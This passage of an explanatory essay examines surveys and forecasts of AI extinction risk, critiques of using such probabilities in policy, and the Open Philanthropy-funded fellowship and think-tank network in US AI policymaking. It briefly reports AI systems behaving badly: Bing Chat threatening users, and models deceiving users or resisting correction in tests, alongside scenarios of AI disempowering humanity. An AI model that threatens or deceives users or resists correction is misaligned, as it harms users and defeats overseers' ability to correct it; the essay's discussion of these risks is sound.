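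A quarter of the survey's respondents gave 1 percent or less, and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. The commentator Richard Hanania drew on this spread in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, where he wrote that outsiders can usually trust a consensus of experts, but that this field "can't agree on anything". That is a fair description of this question but too strong for the field as a whole, since 72 percent of respondents to the same survey wanted more research on AI safety.

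Asking language models does not resolve the disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The models learned from text that people wrote, including text about these surveys, so their answer is not independent evidence.

### Wording and silence

All of these percentages answer a question that combines extinction with "similarly permanent" disempowerment, so a researcher who expects people to survive but be ruled by machines could answer 30 percent while putting extinction near zero. Newspapers that report the figure as the chance that AI kills everyone overstate what the researchers said.

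Small changes in wording can also produce very different answers. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain by anything the respondents knew about AI. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts is unsure of the cause. If respondents are this inconsistent about a date, their views on extinction are unlikely to be much firmer.

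Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10 percent, then removed people it had invited by mistake. The rate in 2023 was about 15 percent. A reader who commented under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. Grace and colleagues say they took significant steps to minimise and evaluate such bias. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, also wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

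Such checks can show whether, for example, professors replied more often than students, but not what the researchers who didn't reply believe. The possible error is large. If everyone who didn't reply in 2024 would have given less than 10 percent, the share of the whole group giving 10 percent or more would be about 5 percent instead of 51, and if they all would have given at least 10 percent, it would be about 95 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't show where between them the true share lies.

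The AI Impacts survey could also understate concern, because it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies. It recruited researchers who had published papers, and those companies now publish less. Statements by insiders in September 2026 suggest that at least some of their researchers are more worried than the average published researcher.

How worried a researcher is also depends on the alternatives. When respondents in 2024 rated scenarios for the next thirty years, 83 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 46 percent had that level of concern about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, since a person can think a disaster has a one in ten chance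 and still worry more about something already happening.

### Forecasters against AI experts

AI researchers have no special training in prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with "superforecasters", people with good records on questions such as elections and wars. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, both groups spent months making forecasts and trying to change one another's minds. The table compares their estimates with those of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

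| Group | Event | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by AI by 2100 | Near 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap, although the organisers paid participants for persuading others. In the institute's follow-up study, sceptics and worried forecasters debated for weeks. Much of their disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI, so unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments does not fully explain the gap. The two sides were closer on the harm that AI might do in the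 longer run.

One reason to trust the superforecasters more is that people trained in forecasting have done better than subject experts in earlier research. That research largely concerned geopolitics, where forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Their record on AI is weaker. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate the danger, but only if more capable systems are harder to control.

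### Does knowledge make people worry?

Severin Field's survey tested one explanation for the disagreement, that sceptical experts haven't encountered the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level, and 111 responded. Respondents rated how well they knew several terms and how much they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

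Many of the experts surveyed knew little about the safety literature, and about 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the power-seeking premise. Those who knew the literature better tended to be more concerned. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

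The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in that answer (the square of the correlation). Field also gave respondents one of four articles to read, ranging from a warning by Stuart Russell to a news story that did not mention extinction. None of the articles changed their views much. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, an introduction to the arguments should have had more effect, though one short passage is a limited test.

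People may instead read the literature because they are already concerned. Someone who fears AI has more reason to learn what "instrumental convergence" means, and may then take a job in AI safety. This is hard to rule out because Field's sample included about ten safety researchers, most from a Cambridge fellowship on AI risk that also supported the study. They disagreed far more strongly than academics that the risks were overstated, scoring 1.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale. A few people who had chosen their careers because of the danger could account for much of the correlation. Field acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

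An audience at Harvard shows how strong self-selection can be. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Among the 89 listeners who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the risk beforehand was between 40 and 60 percent. Unlike the AI Impacts question, this one told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, but that can hardly explain the whole gap from AI Impacts' 5 percent. Listeners who had read a lot about the subject did not start with higher estimates than newcomers did. After the talk, 60 percent of those with little prior knowledge raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs.

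Selection could bias AI researchers' estimates in either direction. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and may also find it easier to believe that the change will be terrible. But people who find the work too dangerous may avoid it or leave, which Kestin and Soares mention as a reason researchers' estimates might be too low. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so lowering the survey estimates slightly to correct for bias would also be a guess.

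### The argument against using the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that governments should ignore these estimates. A forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic can appeal to past cases, a reliable model of how the event would happen, or personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these gives a usable probability of existential catastrophe from AI.

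Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to the one being forecast. An insurer estimates how likely a driver is to crash by looking at drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent. Political events are less alike, but a forecaster could treat Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 as one of many failed negotiations. For extinction by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps estimate whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

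A good enough model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid destroying a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. Physicists can estimate how much dust would ruin harvests worldwide, partly from data on nuclear tests. With AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and no tested theory predicts either. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions behind this comparison much shakier than those about asteroids, and the comparison does not address whether people could control such AI.

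That leaves personal judgement, which people may reasonably trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could show who is good at estimating very rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below a floor ε of 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the floor affects only a fraction ε of the forecasts. Logarithmic scoring, a common method, penalises G by an amount of order ε on those forecasts, so the average penalty over all forecasts is of order ε². Luck makes the average score over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N). To distinguish the penalty from luck, N must be of order 1/ε⁴, or 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses the squared error, N must be of order 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

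A forecaster could therefore say 1 percent whenever the true probability was one in a million, and nobody would notice. But under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this imbalance encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range.

This calculation is less relevant to large errors. A few dozen forecasts would be enough to show that a forecaster was wrong to keep giving 30 percent to events that happened 1 percent of the time, and much of the dispute about AI is over figures that far apart. But this test requires a few dozen events similar enough to extinction by AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious obstacle.

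Narayanan and Kapoor's political conclusion also depends on the premise that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who forbids companies to release models openly must therefore be able to explain to the people harmed by the ban why the danger is real. Citing a median expert estimate of 10 percent gives them no reasoning to examine. Officials may not even have a clear sense of what such a number means. When Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, she called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

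### Replies in defence of forecasts

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials have to estimate the risk whether or not they state their estimate. Anyone who calls a danger "negligible" has made a forecast, but listeners will interpret the word differently. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what percentages they attached to such phrases and found wide variation. Two people who state their numbers can at least see how much they disagree and name events that would change their minds.

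Changes in a forecast may also be useful when its level is doubtful. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45 percent by 28 January and jumped to 70 percent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, two weeks after a prominent news outlet had published an article saying it would not. The forecasters did well at combining scattered evidence about an unusual event, but they could watch troops gather, and they knew within weeks whether they had been right. A rise in p(doom) is harder to interpret, because it might reflect new evidence or only a month of alarming news.

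Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting for events that people can check, such as AI's effects on employment. The Forecasting Research Institute has moved partly toward such forecasts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts see a roughly 25 percent chance of two more large democracies becoming authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. If AI does progress rapidly, people will eventually be able to score that forecast.

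A reader who responded to Narayanan and Kapoor objected that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent, nobody can justify one in a million either. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about the same unmeasurable quantity. They answer part of this objection by arguing that people who want to limit freedom have the burden of proof. That is a defensible rule for making decisions when the risk is unknown, but it does not reduce the risk. An official who favours caution could instead put the burden of proof on AI companies.

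Forecasts may also depend on assumptions about what governments will do, which should worry both sides. As a reader of Hanania pointed out, it would be a mistake to cite a low number as a reason for not acting if the forecaster had assumed that governments would act. Another reader compared AI with asteroids, where forecasters can calculate the danger if nobody intervenes and then ask how much a defence would help. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

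Researchers can reduce this problem by stating what they assume about policy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, did so for harms over the next five years. The experts estimated each harm's severity under two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The difference between two such estimates is closer to what an official needs than p(doom), though it is still a judgement.

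### How much evidence is enough?

Calls for "evidence-based AI policy" usually mean that governments should not impose costly rules until research has shown the risk to be real. Gavin Newsom, governor of California, used this language when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on AI safety. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that industries have long used the same demand to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper by Fred Singer that called the science of global warming too uncertain for drastic action.

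Those examples show that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic, but not that it always is. By 1965 researchers could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can make such a comparison for extinction by AI. Global warming and the ozone hole are closer matches, because scientists predicted damage before they could detect it. But those scientists had physical theories that others could test, which Narayanan and Kapoor find lacking for AI extinction.

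Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about where evidence comes from. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI search assistant, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also fund or employ many of the academics who study AI. Harms that are hard to measure get less attention than those that are easy to measure. A government that waits for evidence may wait a long time if companies decide what to disclose.

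Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to label ingredients is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules soon, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 process rules and related measures, including government institutes that test models, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of serious incidents.

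### One rule at three estimates

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) tries to calculate how much prevention is worth by modeling a planner who weighs faster growth against the danger that AI takes over and humanity dies out. In this model, the planner would pay a great deal for safety even if the probability of catastrophe were low. A much simpler calculation shows why this result does not settle whether a government should adopt a particular rule.

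Apart from the survey estimates, the figures in this example are illustrative. A hypothetical rule slows AI development, costs the world $10 trillion in total and cuts the risk of existential catastrophe by one tenth. If we value the 8 billion lives lost in a catastrophe at $1 million each and ignore later generations, the loss is $8,000 trillion. If p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, the rule's benefit in trillions of dollars is p × 0.1 × 8,000. The low, middle and high estimates of p are the quartiles from the December 2024 survey.

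| Estimate of p | Reduction in risk | Benefit | Worth $10 trillion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1 percentage points | $8 trillion | No |
| 10% | 1 percentage point | $80 trillion | Yes |
| 25% | 2.5 percentage points | $200 trillion | Yes |

The rule is justified only if p is above 1.25 percent. At least half the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a higher estimate, so they would have to approve the rule. At least three quarters of the superforecasters gave a lower one and would have to reject it. The government's judgment of the rule therefore depends on which group it believes, and neither group can prove that it deserves more trust.

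The other assumptions matter as much as p. If the rule cut the risk by only one hundredth, the threshold would be 12.5 percent, and the median researcher would oppose the rule. If the rule raised the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on development to do, no estimate of p would justify it. Nobody has surveyed researchers on how much a given rule would reduce the risk.

Cheap measures raise a different problem because the calculation justifies almost all of them. A testing institute that cost $100 million would be worth having if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one part in 80 million. No one could verify a reduction that small, and a useless institute could claim it too. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A sensible government would want some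 other reason to fund the institute.

Compulsory incident reporting can be justified without an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the reports cost companies $200 million a year and help others prevent one billion-dollar attack every four years. The scheme would save an average of $250 million a year, more than it costs, even if the chance of extinction were zero. It is reasonable to assume that reports would help prevent attacks, because other companies that host AI models could use details of the attack on Hugging Face to protect themselves. When Casper and colleagues compared national policies in February 2025, the European Union required such reports, but Britain and the United States did not.

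Testing capacity has a similar justification, since it helps against ordinary attacks whatever the risk of extinction. Tests can also show how often models deceive their users or resist correction, which would replace some of the guesswork in estimates of extinction risk. A government that feared extinction would probably spend more on testing and look harder for signs of loss of control, but it would not need to settle the size of the risk before starting.

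Most researchers in the 2024 survey wanted more safety research, but they split almost evenly on the pace of AI development: 34 percent would have been most optimistic with faster progress, 34 percent with slower progress and 29 percent with the current speed. National security professionals seem more worried. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of them considered the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported that survey, and a catastrophe in this sense need not mean extinction.

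### The evidence test

Nuclear war is a fairer comparison than asteroids for the evidence test because, as with AI extinction, nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. One country has used nuclear weapons in war, on two cities, and the close calls since then are hard to interpret. Governments still prepare for nuclear war and negotiate to prevent it, though they know that the weapons exist and have much better evidence of what they can do than they have for AI.

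A costly restriction on AI that depended on a survey estimate would not meet that standard. The median superforecaster's estimate and the median researcher's differ by a factor of more than twenty, partly because the questions differ, and no track record shows which is nearer the truth. A government could still defend the restriction if it had evidence about particular systems and about what the rule would achieve. Spending on tests and incident reports meets the standard, because known harms can justify it and the results would improve the evidence. Sunak's case for the British taskforce in 2023 mostly meets it too, because he used the companies' warnings to justify testing, not a new law.

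## How did people worried about extinction gain a place in US policymaking?

Congress has few staff who can follow the arguments about AI well enough to help politicians judge disputed claims. Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, in its *Horizon Institute for Public Service* as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. It also reports that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government, which hires slowly and pays far less than companies do. Donors who feared an AI catastrophe offered to find such experts and pay their salaries.

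The main donor was Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith wrote his report. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), but made the grants that drew attention under its old name.

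### From grants to government posts

Brendan Bordelon described the network in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and in 2021 it gave CSET another $42 million. In the spring of 2023, it gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million to study biosecurity. It also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety several months before that group published the extinction statement.

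The same people moved between these organisations. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and then ran RAND. In September 2023 he also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Remco Zwetsloot, who had helped launch CSET, co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Matheny sat for a time on its advisory board.

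Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon was meant to train people who understood the technology but had no experience of policy. He had met many such people while hiring for CSET, and he knew of few programmes that offered this training. Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for the first class of fellows in 2022 and housed the project until Horizon became a separate nonprofit.

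Horizon fellows train part-time for about ten weeks, then talk to government offices and think tanks that might host them. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon pays the fellow to work there full time for one or two years. In 2023 the base salary was $105,000 for most fellows and generally $70,000 for recent graduates. Zwetsloot did not want to pay much more, because that might attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

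### Who may pay a government adviser?

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofit organisations. Matheny used it to bring Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to the White House to work on AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan, and the government reimbursed the university each month, according to documents the Washington Examiner obtained. In other cases the lending institution pays. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, Cruz complained that agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office. Outsiders therefore have trouble counting them.

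The legal basis for fellows in Congress is less clear. Politico wrote that the 1970 act covers them too, but the Senate Commerce Committee described it only as a way to place people in federal agencies. In practice, Congress accepts fellows from many outside groups. In 2026 TechCongress, a fellowship for technologists, placed the 15 members of its sixteenth cohort in House and Senate offices, according to its *Where They're Serving*.

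Technology companies also pay for fellows. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, December 2023) described a new group working in Congress under the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has long run science fellowships. According to the passage quoted on belfry.rip, the group had six fellows, and its major supporters included Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The passage also mentions hundreds of other fellows across the government who were paid by outside groups. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) noted that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salary of a man who became chief of staff at the White House science office.

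On the available evidence, Horizon's fellows entered government through much the same procedure as other fellows. That gives little reason to think the procedure itself is good. A company that pays for a congressional aide may profit from a particular law, and a foundation that pays for one may want the law to advance its cause. In both cases, the public has an interest in knowing who paid.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

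In October 2023 Politico counted more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks whose salaries came from Open Philanthropy. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. These three were the chief allies of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, in preparing AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license companies that develop advanced AI, also had a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Science Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

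Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president, and one of Open Philanthropy's officers sat on Anthropic's board.

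David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. He asked readers to imagine that AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, had used a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

Zwetsloot replied that Horizon pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had not actively taken part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the programme. It also denied any financial motive, and Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The transfer weakens the charge that he sought personal profit, though the charity still has more to spend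 if Anthropic prospers. It does not resolve Stretton's concern about policy interests, since Open Philanthropy openly wanted government to address catastrophic risks from AI.

The denial of screening needs some qualification, because Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that described suitable candidates as people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests could still have attracted applicants worried about extinction, even if nobody rejected the others. Horizon's later description of the fellowship omitted that sentence.

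Horizon fellows do not all agree with their original funder. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. An unnamed person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows' views on effective altruism vary widely. The essays are better evidence because anyone can read them, but neither the essays nor the unnamed person's account shows what a typical fellow thinks.

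### RAND's part in the 2023 executive order

RAND researchers had tried to influence AI law before President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023. In April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He also told recipients that it was not a RAND report and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott wanted privacy because the proposal was unfinished.

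Alstott also argued his case in public, telling a Senate subcommittee in September about existential risks from AI, particularly those involving biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This is direct evidence that an Open Philanthropy grantee affected how a senator felt about AI, but not that it changed how he voted.

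The evidence of RAND's influence on the order varies in quality. Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the next week, according to the Washington Examiner. Two months later, Bordelon wrote in Politico that RAND researchers were "a driving force" behind the order's requirements for companies to report on their AI work. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023) reproduces the passage. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation", according to Liberty Nation.

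Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the charge in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that, according to Politico, RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which deals with AI safety. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony. Even if he was right, the ideas may not have come from RAND, because Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House and may have recommended what they knew officials already wanted.

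RAND thus acknowledges that it contributed, and only the size of its contribution is disputed. It told Politico that strict guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis, and that Open Philanthropy's grants had no bearing on its recommendations about long-term dangers. But Politico's *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023) reported a wave of concern inside RAND about its ties to the network. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that House members questioned NIST's planned grant to RAND in the same month.

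Government officials often ask outside experts for recommendations, and sometimes for draft text. This becomes a problem if officials do not know who paid for the help, or if they adopt it without consulting anyone who disagrees. The first worry is weak here because Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND were public. The second cannot be judged from the reports about RAND, which contain no evidence about whom else the White House consulted.

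### Horizon after the controversy

Cruz began a wider inquiry in July 2024, when he asked four agencies for records of AI staff paid from outside the government. He claimed that "large AI technology companies" were using such staff to shape policy from within, and named Moskovitz as a funder of fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz confused Moskovitz's charity with the companies Moskovitz had invested in. Late that year Cruz turned to a British research group, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations trying to influence American AI policy had failed to register as foreign agents.

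The Horizon Institute for Public Service kept its access under both parties. In 2025, the Washington Examiner found that Horizon had sent fellows to nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, and others to the White House, the Defense and Commerce departments and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Horizon was still recruiting in the summer of 2026, when it advertised jobs that would begin in 2027.

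Many fellows remain in Washington after their funding ends. Founders Pledge counted more than 50 placements and found that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The Horizon Institute for Public Service later advertised that more than 90 percent of alumni had moved into full-time policy roles. Both organisations have a reason to present Horizon as successful, but the figures are plausible because Horizon chooses people who want such careers. Because fellows stay, the programme's influence outlasts the fellowships. The Senate Commerce Committee, for instance, hired its Horizon fellow as a permanent employee.

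Horizon's funding has become harder to trace to a single donor. According to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, it received $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, including $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, another foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The filings record no grant from Good Ventures in 2024, when about 97 percent of Horizon's $11.5 million in grants came through donor-advised funds. These charities pass on money for donors whose names do not appear in such records. Horizon may have won over new supporters, as Zwetsloot said it needed to, or some of the money may still come from Moskovitz. Skaggs's complaint about disclosure therefore applies more strongly to 2024 than to the first class, whose funder was publicly known.

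### Did the fellows change policy?

To show that a fellow changed a law, a critic would need evidence that the fellow proposed or drafted a provision and that the office would not have adopted it anyway. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner identified a provision that meets both conditions.

The closest case concerns Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. When the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the act, Banks's office did not respond, which doesn't show that the fellow was involved. Even if the fellow had written the whole bill, it would be weak evidence of concern about extinction, because many people who worry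 about China's army want the same restrictions.

Horizon's own profiles confirm that two other fellows worked on related policy. One supported export controls while at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces them. As the Washington Examiner describes them, the profiles don't credit either fellow with a particular rule.

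Buchanan had more power than a typical fellow, and the news site Semafor called him a key architect of the Biden administration's attempt to restrict chip exports. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions, but the administration rescinded them. The Washington Examiner reported that some people see a conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had funded Buchanan's former employer and invested in Anthropic. Buchanan answered that he had followed all the ethics rules and reported only to Biden and senior White House staff. The paper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the shared opinion does not show that anyone gave Buchanan instructions.

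Accounts of what the fellows do differ. Open Philanthropy's website said that they would be involved in "drafting legislation". The offices that Politico contacted stressed that fellows were supervised, or said that they mostly did other work. Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was working on licensing. Either side's account may be slanted, because the programme benefits from sounding important to applicants and senators benefit from being seen to make their own decisions.

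A link between hosting a fellow and writing AI bills would appear even if fellows had no influence, because a senator who already cares about AI is more likely to want an expert on it. A better test would compare what similar offices did before and after fellows arrived, including offices that wanted a fellow but did not get one.

This network's most ambitious proposal, licensing for advanced AI, failed. Alstott and Matheny supported it, as did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose research Open Philanthropy had funded. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley included it in their legislative framework, but in November 2026 American developers could still refuse government testing. That failure counts against the claim that the network took over Washington, although advisers can affect which subjects politicians discuss even when the laws they want don't pass.

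### How the money compares

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). That is about 23 times what Open Philanthropy set aside that year for the first Horizon fellows. Including Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks makes the ratio much smaller.

| Source of money | Purpose | Amount | Period |
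| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | First class of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| All recorded grant-makers | Horizon | $30.1 million | 2022–2024 |
| Open Philanthropy | RAND's work on AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million | April–May 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 |
| Five technology companies | Federal lobbying on all subjects | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |

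The grants to CSET, spread over three years, come to about $32 million a year, almost half of what the five companies spent on lobbying in 2022. But CSET spent its money on research, much of it unrelated to extinction, and the companies also lobbied on matters other than AI. The lobbying total also excludes what companies gave to think tanks, fellowships and political campaigns. No fully comparable figures exist, but the companies clearly had more money for direct persuasion.

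Groups concerned with present harms compared Open Philanthropy's network with civil-rights groups. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the network was far richer and better organised than the civil-rights groups trying to brief Congress on AI. Both complaints can be true, since the network could be weak compared with Google and still much stronger than a civil-rights organisation.

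Industry's advantage soon became visible. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a 2024 Politico article, describes a loose campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, and links it to a softening among key lawmakers. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out", was by then unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. *Capitol Hill Climbing*, by cainhillier, cites a count by the reform group Issue One showing that Meta had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress in 2024, or roughly 67 lobbyists. By comparison, the Washington Examiner found Horizon fellows in 15 congressional offices over several years.

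Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that the five companies still outspent the specialist AI developers on lobbying in early 2026, although the developers' spending was rising. By then supporters of the industry had also set up super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, so lobbying totals alone understate the industry's political spending in 2026.

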